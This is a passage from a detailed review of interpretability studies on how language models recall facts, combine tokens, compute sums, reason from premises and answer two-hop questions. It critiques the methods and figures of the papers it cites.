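*Beyond Importance* (2026) reports a similar order in GPT-2 small with a different test. It swaps components' outputs between prompts and measures how much the result varies. In a late attention layer, the effect fell from 0.067 to 0.014 when both prompts had the same subject, but hardly changed when they had the same relation. In the first MLP, sharing the relation lowered the effect from 0.214 to 0.081, while sharing the subject lowered it only to 0.172. Because an MLP moves nothing between positions, the second result shows that the model processes the relation early, but not that the relation has already reached the last position.

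### Partial answers that add up

The third step sounds like a lookup in which the relation selects one fact and ignores the rest. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less tidy process in Pythia-2.8B. They calculated how much each head directly adds to the score of each possible next word, and divided this by the token that the head was attending to. Several kinds of component contributed to the right answer:

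| Component | Where it gets its information | What it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "Michael Jordan" | Facts about Jordan, whether or not they fit the question |
| Relation heads | "plays the sport of" | Many sports |
| Mixed heads | Both | The right sport, along with many others |
| MLPs at the last position | The vector at that position | Many sports |

The two sets of heads can produce the right answer together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "basketball", "NBA" and "USA", while the relation heads add 2 to "basketball", "tennis" and "golf". Only "basketball" gets 4. Converting scores to probabilities makes it $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as each of the others, even though neither set of heads singled it out.

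The clearest evidence comes from heads that raise the scores of wrong answers. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still adds substantially to the score of "basketball". By contrast, what relation heads add hardly depends on the subject. This explains why the model's top predictions often include other facts about the subject and wrong answers of the right type.

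Additive recall is compatible with the selection that Geva and colleagues describe, because the relation can still affect how strongly a subject head attends to the subject. But it makes their knockout results harder to interpret. Chughtai and colleagues found that mixed heads often get some information about the subject from the relation tokens, which come after the subject and can already have received that information. Blocking the relation tokens may therefore also remove part of the subject's contribution.

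Their evidence is limited because the dataset was small and hand-written, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten words. The main measure also covers only a head's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later components.

Later work has kept the overall outline. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes subject information gathering at the last subject token as part of a "canonical picture" and treats additive recall as a refinement. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows mathematically that even a one-layer model without MLPs can recall facts using one head for the subject and another for the relation. This makes addition a plausible strategy for a network to learn, but it doesn't show how large models divide recall among their components.

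### The same facts in other languages

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) repeated the knockouts in three multilingual models. XGLM and EuroLLM generate text from left to right, as GPT-2 does, while mT5 reads the prompt with a separate encoder. In all three, blocking the subject again did the most damage in later layers. But the relation didn't always come first. In XGLM, blocking the other tokens did the most damage in early layers but continued to matter through the final ones. In EuroLLM and mT5, the damage from blocking them peaked once in early layers and again in late ones.

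The knockouts couldn't show what these tokens supplied at each stage, so the researchers patched the vector at the last position. Copying this vector from "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is" in the middle layers tends to produce "Berlin", which combines the first prompt's relation with the second prompt's country.

Patching vectors between prompts in different languages showed that in XGLM and EuroLLM, the last position received the relation first, then the output language, and finally the answer. For example, inserting a middle-layer vector from "France's capital is" into a Spanish question about the official language of France would make the model answer "París", with the Spanish spelling. A vector from a slightly later layer would also carry over English as the output language. In mT5, the relation and the output language arrived at about the same time.

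The extraction step varied more across languages. Attention did most of the extraction in English, but in XGLM and EuroLLM the MLPs did it for most other languages. The claim that the subject is transferred to the last position therefore seems to generalise better than the claim that attention extracts the answer.

### Does composition happen at a fixed depth?

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, argue that models don't combine words into larger meanings at any fixed layer. They reason that if a model has already joined the tokens of a word, replacing their vectors with a single vector should do little harm. At a chosen layer, they merge the tokens of every word, or of every phrase that a grammar parser identifies, and let the model continue with the shorter sequence. They test models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters on naming a term from its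 definition, giving a synonym, and giving a more general term.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on the definition task when the researchers merged each word's tokens. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly before the merge.

| Model | Merged vector | Merged at 1% of depth | At 25% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Average of the tokens | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
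| GPT-2 Large | Last token only | 23.1 | 19.4 | 6.3 |
| Qwen-3B | Average of the tokens | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-3B | Last token only | 14.9 | 17.9 | 5.3 |
| Gemma-2B | Average of the tokens | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 |
| Gemma-2B | Last token only | 98.5 | 88.5 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Average of the tokens | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last token only | 100.0 | 94.6 | 60.4 |

Merging usually does less damage in later layers, but it doesn't suddenly become harmless at any depth. Gemma-2B even loses more from averaging at 75% of depth than at 25%. Merging whole phrases caused sharp losses on the synonym and general-term tasks. Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that training to predict the next token encourages models to keep tokens separate for as long as possible, though the experiments don't test this directly. They also conclude that larger models are more fragile, but the evidence is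 mixed. Qwen-3B lost more than Qwen-1.5B at 25% of depth, while Llama 3 8B lost less than its 3-billion-parameter version.

Their controls show that the damage depends on which tokens are merged, a narrower conclusion than the one about composition in general. In fine-tuned versions of three models, merging random groups of tokens lowered accuracy by 8 to 55 points more than merging the tokens within each word. One would expect this if the models had at least partly joined the pieces of words.

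The near-total losses at 1% of depth are also odd. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so many common words are single tokens, which the merge shouldn't change. Keeping only the last token of the other words seems unlikely to ruin almost every answer unless it also disrupts something else, perhaps the token positions or the first token of the prompt.

Much of the apparent conflict with the work on names comes from studying different kinds of combination. A model can't work out who Michael Jordan is from the meanings of "Michael" and "Jordan", so it has to recognise the pair and retrieve what it has stored about him. But it can work out what a definition means from the words and their grammar, even if it has never seen that combination before. Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that the last token can stand in for a whole named entity or number, but they object to treating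 this as a general rule for phrases.

The tests also differ in strictness. Kaplan and colleagues show that one vector contains enough information to recover a word, and Geva and colleagues show that the last position usually doesn't need to attend directly to the earlier tokens of a name. In both cases, the rest of the model can still use those earlier tokens. Merging removes them for every later layer and position, so it can do damage even if the last token holds the complete word.

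The results for ordinary split words are harder to reconcile. Kaplan and colleagues could recover most such words from the last token by layer 7 of Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3 8B, keeping only the last token at about layer 8 lowered performance by 94.6 points. The models and tasks differ, and merging changes the length of the sequence, so these results don't directly contradict each other. A fairer test would merge only the words the model can already repeat from their last token, while leaving all positions unchanged.

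In the spider prompt, "the animal that spins webs" is a new description, not a stored name like "Michael Jordan", so a model might process it differently. The results for names give some reason to look for a representation of the spider at "webs", the last token of the description, but little reason to expect it there in the first few layers.

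## How are numbers and premises in a prompt brought together?

To complete "42 + 20 - 15 =", a model has to combine numbers and operations that are all in the prompt, whereas completing "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" requires a fact that the prompt doesn't contain. The causal mask leaves two main ways to combine the numbers. The vector at "20" could take in the 42 and hold the running total, 62, for later positions to use. Alternatively, each number could stay at its own position until the last position collects all three.

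### Mental arithmetic

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how few transfers a model needs for such sums. They gave Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, problems with two or three numbers from 0 to 100. The model had to answer in a single token, so it couldn't write out intermediate steps. The researchers then restricted the network in three stages (layer numbers start at 0):

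1. In layers 0 to 14, no position can use the particular numbers at other positions.
2. In layers 15 and 16, the last position can attend to all positions, but every other position can attend only to itself and the first token.
3. From layer 17 on, the last position can also attend only to itself and the first token.

The first token stays open because it acts as an attention sink, and blocking it ruined the model's performance.

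Stages 2 and 3 are attention knockouts. Stage 1 uses a different technique, because blocking attention in 15 layers would also remove what a position picks up about the general format, such as that it belongs to a sum of three numbers. Mamidanna and colleagues replace the vector at each position $i$, as it stands after layer 14, with its average over many prompts $p'$ of the same type that have the same token at that position:

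$$\tilde{x}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\,x_i(p') \;\big|\; p'_i = p_i\,\big]$$

At "20", the average covers prompts that start with "7 + 20", "63 + 20" and so on. It preserves the 20 and its role as the second number, but not the 42. Under these restrictions, the model can combine 42 and 20 only at the last position.

The researchers found the limits using sums of the form A + B + C. Performance collapsed when they extended stage 1 by one layer, and a single transfer layer in stage 2 was not enough. They then applied the same restrictions to other problems and to Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often the full model was right and how many of those correct answers the restricted model kept.

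| Problem | Llama 3 8B, full model | Kept | Llama 3.1 8B, full model | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| A + B − C | 93.2% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 97.4% |
| A − B + C | 29.6% | 31.2% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| A − B − C | 74.8% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| A + B | 96.2% | 85.4% | 95.3% | 77.1% |
| A − B | 89.9% | 98.7% | 51.8% | 88.9% |
| A × B | 93.7% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 50.3% |
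| A ÷ B | 96.6% | 88.7% | 81.4% | 77.9% |

The one very low figure is for a problem the full model usually gets wrong. Multiplication loses more than addition under the restrictions, so it probably uses some of the transfers they remove. Wording also matters, since Llama 3 8B kept 85.4% of its answers to "A+B=" but all of its answers to "The sum of A and B is".

To check that the intact model also relies on these layers, the researchers blocked the last position from attending to the other tokens in one layer at a time. Blocking layer 15 caused a large drop in performance on every problem, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two. Since blocking a single layer often has little effect, this is strong evidence that the transfer normally happens in these layers. Very few heads are needed for the transfer. On A + B + C, the otherwise intact model was still 98.8% accurate without 59 of the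 64 heads in the two layers. Three of the five remaining heads each attend to a different number.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found the same boundary in Llama 3 8B with different tests, using sums with three-digit answers. Copying the last position's vector from one prompt into another never transferred the first prompt's answer up to layer 15, and always did from layer 16 on. (Yan counts layers from 1 and calls this layer 17.) Removing the attention output of every layer after 16 left accuracy at 99.9% or more, but removing layer 16's as well brought it close to zero. These tests alone can't show whether the two numbers or their finished sum moves to the last position, but the restrictions in *All for One* can, because they prevent the sum from forming anywhere earlier.

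*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) applies the logit lens at the last position after each attention layer. In four layers, numbers get 87–99% of the probability on average, but the study suggests that the model may need to attend explicitly to only one operand. The logit lens would miss a number that arrives in another form, so the result is only weak evidence against separate heads for each number.

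A model can still calculate in steps after collecting the numbers at the last position. Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, gave Llama 3.2 3B expressions such as "2 + 3 * 3", where the intermediate result is 9. The logit lens showed the intermediate result in 63.6% of the 4,401 expressions that the model solved. It first appeared between layers 16 and 27, always after an MLP, which is late enough to be consistent with a calculation at the last position.

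The same study found that removing the attention output in layer 0 made 95.7% of the answers wrong. This is compatible with the finding that numbers don't need to interact before layer 15, because removing attention also removes information about the format, which the averages in stage 1 preserve. When Mamidanna and colleagues tried four simpler ways of isolating the positions in early layers, the restricted model got no answers right.

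Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell from an operator's vector whether its operation is performed first or second, and it was right every time. But the plus sign in "2 + 3 * 3" comes before the multiplication sign, so its vector can't contain information about the multiplication. The classifier can still guess correctly because every expression in the data mixes addition or subtraction with multiplication or division, so the operator alone gives the answer. Its accuracy is not good evidence that the model has already worked out the order of operations at the operators.

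The pattern in *All for One* does not hold when the numbers appear in a story or a program. When Llama 3 8B has to add John's cookies to Jane's, the full model is right 99.8% of the time, but the restricted model still gets only 0.5% of those answers right. For a one-line Python program that adds two variables, the figure is 0.1%. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that such prompts need extra components for understanding language or code. But the averages should still contain whatever prompts with the same template share, including the word "together", so the restrictions probably removed information about the particular numbers. Perhaps that information first moves to other tokens, such as "cookies" or the variable names, or reaches the last position in other layers.

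The pattern also fits older models less well. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, the transfer starts earlier and takes seven or eight layers, and the restricted models kept only 44–79% of the correct answers to problems with two numbers. All four models in the study represent each number as one token. The study doesn't cover models such as Qwen and Gemma, which split numbers into digits and would have to combine the digits too.

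### Two premises and a distracting chain

A model uses every number in a plain sum, but when it reasons from premises it often has to select the ones that belong together. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines prompts such as "Ben is the father of Jack. Jack is the father of Luke. Therefore, Ben is the grandfather of". Llama 2 7B could complete these correctly. When the prompt also described a second family, say Tom, Sam and Max, the probability of "Luke" fell by about half, and "Max" became about equally likely. The same happened with prompts about places, languages and biological species. The model seemed able to pick out the names that could end a chain, but not the chain the question was about.

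Fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain largely fixed this. The model then gave the right answer a high probability even when the prompt contained five chains, although its training prompts had contained only two each.

To find out what a model might learn in such training, Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer on a simplified version of the task. Each premise is a pair of symbols, the premises from five chains appear in mixed order, and the last token is the first symbol of one chain. If the symbols were names, the input would contain "Ben Jack", "Jack Luke" and the pairs from four other families, and end with "Ben".

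For the first several hundred training steps, this model also guesses between the end points. In layer 2, each child's position collects the names of all parents that came before it. In layer 3, the last position averages over all the children, and the collected parents count negatively. "Jack" is added once as Ben's child and subtracted once as Luke's father, so it cancels out. "Luke" and "Max" never appear as parents, so both remain.

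After about 800 steps, accuracy jumps to nearly 100%, and the attention maps show a different sequence of hops:

1. In layer 1, each child's position takes in the name of its parent. The first "Jack" now also holds "Ben", and "Luke" also holds "Jack".
2. In layer 2, the last position, "Ben", attends to the position that took in "Ben" and copies "Jack" from it.
3. In layer 3, the last position uses "Jack" to find the position that took in "Jack", and copies "Luke" from it.

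The last two steps each work like an induction head, and the premises meet at the last position. Earlier theoretical work had proposed a different solution, in which the position of "Luke" uses its copy of "Jack" to find the first "Jack" and copies "Ben" from there. The premises would then meet at "Luke", and the last position would only have to find the end point that holds "Ben". This solution needs far fewer layers for long chains, because the number of layers grows with $\log k$ for $k$ premises, while the sequence that the model learned needs $k + 1$. With two premises, both need three layers, so the proposed solution had no advantage in depth on this task.

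The evidence for the learned sequence comes mainly from attention maps. The researchers showed that skipping the MLPs barely affects accuracy, but they didn't block individual hops. A simulation with only three parameters, one for each step of the sequence, reproduced the sudden jump in accuracy but not the earlier phase of guessing. This supports the idea that learning the sequence causes the jump.

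The fine-tuned Llama 2 7B handles more chains than it was trained on, and Guo and colleagues argue from this that it uses the same sequence. But the alternative would also work with any number of distracting chains, so this result doesn't show where a large model joins the premises. Not all models guess without fine-tuning, since Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer a higher probability with several distracting chains. These are all small base models from 2023 and 2024, far weaker than current ones.

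Another small model solves its task one step per layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths in a tree. The model's "deduction heads" move information one level up the tree in each of several consecutive layers.

### Rules, facts and a question

*A Implies B* (2024) traces a longer chain in pretrained models. A typical prompt contains the rules "K or M implies N" and "R implies S", the facts that K is true, M is false and R is true, and a request for the truth value of N. The model has to write a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, so its first token should be "K". To choose it, the model must find the rule about N and then the true fact among that rule's conditions. Given a few worked examples, Gemma-2-9B was right on about 83% of these problems and Mistral-7B on about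 70%.

For patching, the researchers asked about S instead of N, which changes the first token from "K" to "R". In Gemma-2-9B, this identified 13 important heads, which fall into four groups:

| Heads | Receiving position | Where they mostly attend | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | "N" in the question | The end of the rule about N | 19–23 |
| Rule-moving | Last position | "N" in the question | 20–24 |
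| Fact-processing | Last position | The relevant fact | 24–26 |
| Decision | Last position | The variable that starts the proof | 28–30 |

The question and the rule therefore come together at the variable in the question, and the facts join them at the last position. Apart from the first, the MLPs had little effect, which makes sense because the task is mostly finding the right token and copying it.

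Patching the queries, keys and values separately supports these roles. The rule-moving heads affect the answer through their values, so they attend to the same place whatever the question is and pass on the information there. To test the rule-locating heads, the researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer. Giving these heads the keys from the swapped prompt still reduced the correct token's lead, as expected if the heads then retrieved the wrong rule.

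To test whether the circuit is sufficient, the researchers ran the original prompt but fixed all heads outside the circuit at their outputs for the other question. The table shows the correct token's lead as a share of its normal lead. A value of −1 means that the answer to the other question leads by as much as the correct answer normally does.

| Heads free to respond to the original question | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
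|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four groups | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except rule-moving | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision | −1.11 | −0.89 |

A small set of heads is thus nearly enough, and every group is needed. This holds only for the part of the computation that depends on the question, because the fixed heads still supply everything the two prompts have in common, including any earlier processing of the rules and facts.

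The researchers call the models' reasoning "lazy" because the circuit becomes active only after the question. Comparing prompts with different questions can't establish this, since the causal mask makes all vectors before the question identical in both prompts. The rule-locating heads attend to the end of a rule rather than to its conditions, so the model may already have gathered "K or M" there. Better evidence comes from prompts in which K and M swap truth values. In Mistral-7B, patching queries and values at the positions of the facts had little effect, so the model seems to compute little there before the question, though this test doesn't cover the rules.

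The same four groups appear in Gemma-2-27B, but the sequence is less strict. Some fact-processing heads affect the output directly instead of going through the decision heads. The larger model also had to handle rules with "and", and it has additional heads that attend to "and" and "or".

### Concepts that the examples only imply

Sometimes the prompt doesn't state how its pieces are related. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025), a typical prompt is "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,", which the model should continue with "Ottawa". The model has to recall some geography and also infer from the examples that the two places in each pair are in the same country, and that the second is its capital.

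The researchers tested whether Gemma-2-27B represents the country as an intermediate step toward the answer. They used one prompt asking for the calling code of a university's country and another asking for the capital of a city's country. If the first prompt ends with a Swiss university and the second with Birmingham, the model should answer "Bern" when a head that carries only the country is patched from the first into the second.

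One pair of heads in layer 24 had this effect. With 20 examples in the prompt, patching the pair at the last position made the predicted capital the top answer in over 40% of cases and put it in the top ten in at least 73%. Without the patch, its rank was typically in the hundreds or thousands. With two examples, the patch often failed, even though the heads' outputs already differed somewhat between countries. More examples therefore seem both to make the country's representation clearer and to help later layers use it. Gemma-2-2B has a weaker and noisier version of the mechanism.

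The MLPs at the last position mostly determine whether the answer should be a capital or a calling code, and contribute little to finding the country. The attention heads therefore probably move the country from the position of the city's name, where earlier layers could have retrieved it.

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to the spider prompt. They gave Llama 3.1 70B pairs of descriptions and words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite" followed by an arrow, to which the correct answer was "moon". With 24 example pairs, the model was right 88% of the time.

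Xu and colleagues looked for a subspace, or limited set of directions, in which the relations between concepts stay similar through the middle and late layers. To test its role, they corrupted part of the prompt and restored only the component of the last position's vector that lies in the subspace:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{corrupted}} + P\,(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})$$

The matrix $P$ projects a vector onto the subspace. Restoring this component around layer 40 of 80 recovered 91% of the lost log-probability when the descriptions in the examples were corrupt, and 88% when the words were corrupt. When the final description was corrupt, the recovery reached 98% at about layer 42. Restoring the component in random subspaces of the same size recovered much less.

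Keeping only the subspace and deleting the rest of the vector left performance nearly normal in most layers. Deleting the subspace instead lowered the probability of the right word to roughly a third in the most sensitive layers. The subspace therefore holds enough information for the answer, but the model can get some of that information elsewhere.

The researchers patched individual heads to see how the subspace forms. The heads that matter for information from the examples are in layers 17 to 40, and before layer 38 they attend mostly to the examples. After about layer 40, heads attend more to the new description and the final arrow. This suggests the model first uses the examples to represent possible answers, then uses the description to select one. Because the interventions target the arrow, they don't show whether the model had already identified the moon at "satellite".

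### Last position or an earlier one?

For plain sums, the evidence favours the view that the model combines the numbers at the last position, because only *All for One* prevents it from combining them at any earlier position and tests whether it still works. The studies of countries and descriptions intervene at the last position, so they would find the concept there even if it had formed earlier. In the logic task, the model makes at least one combination before the last position, at the variable in the question.

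How much the model has to combine seems to matter. *A Implies B* also covers a three-layer transformer trained only on a longer version of the logic task. When the question is about the simple chain of rules, a classifier can predict the first token of the proof with over 97% accuracy from the model's representation at the question's variable after layer 2. The heads in layer 3 then put over 90% of their attention weight on that position. When the question is about a chain with "and" or "or", the classifier's accuracy is only 27%. The layer 3 heads then put less than 5% of their weight on that position and attend to the rules and facts instead. The same network joins the pieces at different positions depending on the problem.

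Whether a model combines tokens early may also depend on whether the combination will be useful whatever comes next. "Michael" and "Jordan" usually refer to the same person however the sentence continues, so joining them early makes sense. The running total in "42 + 20" is useful if a minus sign follows, but not if the prompt continues with "* 15". Similarly, when the rules come before the question, they don't determine which rule will be needed.

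Mamidanna and colleagues suggest another explanation for sums: training on next-token prediction devotes each position to predicting its own next token, leaving no capacity for intermediate results. But training also adjusts the vector at a position according to how later positions use it, and the work on names shows that models prepare information in this way. A more direct test would put the question before the rules, or the operations before the numbers. If early combination depends on whether the prompt has already indicated what will be useful, the model should then combine the pieces earlier.

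By this reasoning, "the animal that spins webs" is more like a name than a sum, because it describes a spider whatever the question is about. This is another reason to look for the representation of "spider" at the token "webs".

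## Is a two-step question answered in two internal steps?

Answering the spider prompt requires knowing which animal spins webs and how many legs that animal has. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Their standard examples chain facts about named people and places, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". One fact leads from the song to John Lennon, and another leads from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that the prompt never names. A person would normally work out the bridge first, but a model that has to answer without writing out any steps might not.

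A hop between facts is different from an attention hop. The MLPs at "Imagine" might recall Lennon along with many other facts about the song, without any attention hop. If the model first has to bring the word "performer" to that position, the same step needs at least one attention hop. Recalling even a single fact can take several stages. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) finds that recall can skip layers, and that one model can have several equivalent paths to the same fact. So a model might use Lennon as the bridge without dividing its layers neatly into two blocks.

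### Three accounts

The model might find Lennon and then look up his spouse. It might instead have learned a shortcut from "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono", since the two names often occur in the same texts. Or it might do both in parallel and combine the results. The accounts agree about some tests and disagree about others:

| Possible result | Bridge first | Shortcut | Both in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
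| The vector at "Imagine" reveals Lennon | Expected | Possible | Expected |
| Blocking attention from "Imagine" to the last position lowers the answer's probability | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| The model gives the same answer when the prompt leaves out the song or the word "performer" | Unlikely | Expected | Possible |
| The answer appears inside the model before Lennon does | Unlikely | Expected | Possible |
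| Replacing Lennon with another singer changes the answer to that singer's spouse | Expected | Unlikely | Expected in part |

Finding Lennon in the vector at "Imagine" is weak evidence, because that vector may hold many facts about the song whether or not the model uses them. Knockout at this position has a different problem, which is that it removes both the bridge and the starting point of a shortcut, since "Imagine" names the song and is also the last word of the description of Lennon.

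*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types and three Llama 2 models. Changing "the singer of 'Thriller'" to "the singer of 'Superstition'" in a prompt should make the model represent Stevie Wonder, the "bridge" to the answer, more strongly. Measured with the logit lens, such changes had the expected effect in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. In about 60% of cases, nudging the model's internal vector further towards the bridge moved its output closer to its output for a prompt that names the bridge.

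The two effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated effects with rates of 70% and 60% would coincide 42% of the time, so the joint rate adds little to the separate ones. The joint rate also varied widely by prompt type. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it exceeded 64% for up to 12 of the 52 types.

### Following the bridge through the network

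Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced where the bridge and the answer appear. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested four Llama and two Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they removed questions that it could answer from an incomplete prompt, for example by completing "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". From the rest, they compared 172 to 656 questions per model that it answered correctly, and for which it also knew the bridge, with 202 to 595 where it knew both facts separately but failed to combine them.

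They read each vector with a method called Patchscopes, which inserts it into a second prompt. That prompt contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and the model has to add one more. If the vector represents Lennon, the model should describe Lennon. Unlike the logit lens, Patchscopes can reveal an entity in early layers, before its name ranks high among the possible next words.

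The table shows how often this worked on correctly answered questions, with the average layer at which it first did:

| Model (number of layers) | Bridge at the end of the description | Bridge at the last position | Answer at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 15.3 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 34%, layer 18.2 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
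| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 37%, layer 14.3 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 46%, layer 35.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 75%, layer 11.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 66%, layer 12.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge appears at the end of the description ("Imagine") before the answer appears at the last position ("is"). Biran and colleagues conclude that the early layers resolve the first fact and the later layers the second. The bridge-first account predicts this order, and the filter makes simple shortcuts less likely.

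The results at the last position fit the two-step account less well. If the model moved Lennon's identity there and then looked up his spouse, Lennon should appear before Ono. But in three of the four Llama models, the answer appears before the intermediate entity on average. This may be an artefact, because the averages cover different sets of questions. Attention might also move facts about Lennon that the model had already recalled at "Imagine", without moving his identity.

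The method is also lenient, because one correct description per vector was enough. The researchers inserted each vector at every layer of the second prompt and generated three descriptions each time, which makes 96 attempts per vector in a 32-layer model. The bridge was also readable in 41–78% of the questions that the models got wrong, so a readable bridge doesn't mean the model will use it.

To test whether the last position depends on the description, Biran and colleagues blocked attention from "Imagine" to "is" in windows of seven layers. They also used Patchscopes and the logit lens to look for the bridge at the last position. At least one of the three tests detected a transfer in 78–97% of correctly answered questions. On average, the transfer was first detected at layers 10 to 15 in the smaller models and layer 29 in the largest. The figures pool the three tests, so they don't show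 how often blocking attention alone changed an answer.

The second step seems to rely more on MLPs than recalling a single fact does. At the last position, MLP layers in all six models were more likely than attention layers to add a vector whose top word was the prediction. In Llama 2 13B, MLP layers did this on 69% of correctly answered questions and attention layers on 29%. When Geva and colleagues studied single facts in GPT-2 and GPT-J, attention layers did it more often than MLP layers. A second lookup at the last position would explain the difference, though the models differ too.

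Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, looked for the attention heads behind the transfer in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They selected heads that matter when the model has to infer the bridge but less when the prompt names it. Some of these heads were shared across five languages. Replacing their outputs with averages raised the prediction loss 39 to 89 times as much as doing the same to random heads. The shared heads therefore matter for two-hop questions, but it is less certain that they carry the bridge. Ranking heads only by their importance for the whole question gives almost the same order (a correlation of 0.96), and the researchers used Patchscopes to check for the bridge only in a separate group of language-specific heads.

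### Giving the model a second pass

If the second lookup happens late, the model may reach Lennon but have too few suitable layers left to find Ono. (The reasons for such failures are a subject of their own.) Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching:

1. Run the model on a question it gets wrong and record the vector at one position in a late layer.
2. Run the same prompt again and insert that vector at the same position in an earlier layer.
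3. Let the model continue from there, so that the vector passes through the layers in between a second time.

Depending on the model, back-patching produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed questions when applied at "Imagine" and for 36–62% when applied at the last position. It adds no new information, so the corrected answers must come from knowledge the model already had.

These rates count a question as repaired if any pair of layers works. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs, so some answers are probably correct by luck, and nobody knows in advance which pair to use. Biran and colleagues therefore present back-patching as a way to analyse models rather than a practical fix. The correctly answered questions stayed at 100%, but this means little because each question needs only one harmless pair.

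Back-patching supports the idea that more processing helps, but not specifically that the model needs another lookup from the bridge. A second pass could also strengthen a direct association between the song and Ono.

### Telling shortcuts from reasoning

In *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of answer directly. They labelled a question as a shortcut if the model could still answer it with part of the prompt missing. To be labelled "latent reasoning", a question had to show no shortcut in these tests and have a single correct answer, and the model had to name the right bridge when it wrote out its steps. For Llama 2 7B, they found 1,878 shortcut questions and 328 reasoning questions. More than half of the 4,728 questions got neither label.

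Blocking attention (knockout) from the last position to the subject, such as "Machu Picchu", affected both groups similarly. It lowered the answer's probability by 40–50% at the peak, though the effect came slightly earlier for shortcuts.

The content of the subject's vector differed much more. As Geva and colleagues had done for subjects, the researchers measured the share of the logit lens's top words, here 1,000, that were related to the bridge. In Llama 2 7B it was 58% for reasoning questions and 5% for shortcuts. For words related to the final answer, the shares were similar, at 38% and 35%. They combine the two measures into one score:

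$$\mathrm{ARR} = \log\frac{\text{share of words related to the bridge}}{\text{share of words related to the answer}}$$

With these averages, reasoning questions score $\log(58/38) = 0.42$ and shortcuts score $\log(5/35) = -1.95$. Classifying a question as reasoning when its score is positive matched the labels in 86–92% of cases across eight models. The labels themselves come from the model's behaviour, and the many questions that fit neither label are probably the hardest to classify.

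Two interventions make the difference more convincing. Reducing the bridge-related part of the subject's vector lowered the probability of the right answer on reasoning questions. Making the same change on shortcut questions would be a useful control, since it should have little effect there if the labels are right. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on text that pairs subjects with final answers. On reasoning questions, the share of bridge-related words fell from 58% to 27%, while the share of answer-related words barely changed. Bridge-related information therefore seems to decrease when training links subjects directly to answers.

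Some tasks seem to favour a direct route from the start. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B on tasks it solved correctly. When the model had to give the Spanish word for a word's antonym, the English antonym appeared first. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared. In 82% of examples, the signal for the intermediate answer was either strong or almost absent.

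The intermediate answer tended to be missing when one simple mapping could turn the input words' vectors into the answers' vectors ($r^2 = 0.65$ across tasks). Its presence was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$). A second method of reading the vectors gave similar results.

### Several possible bridges at once

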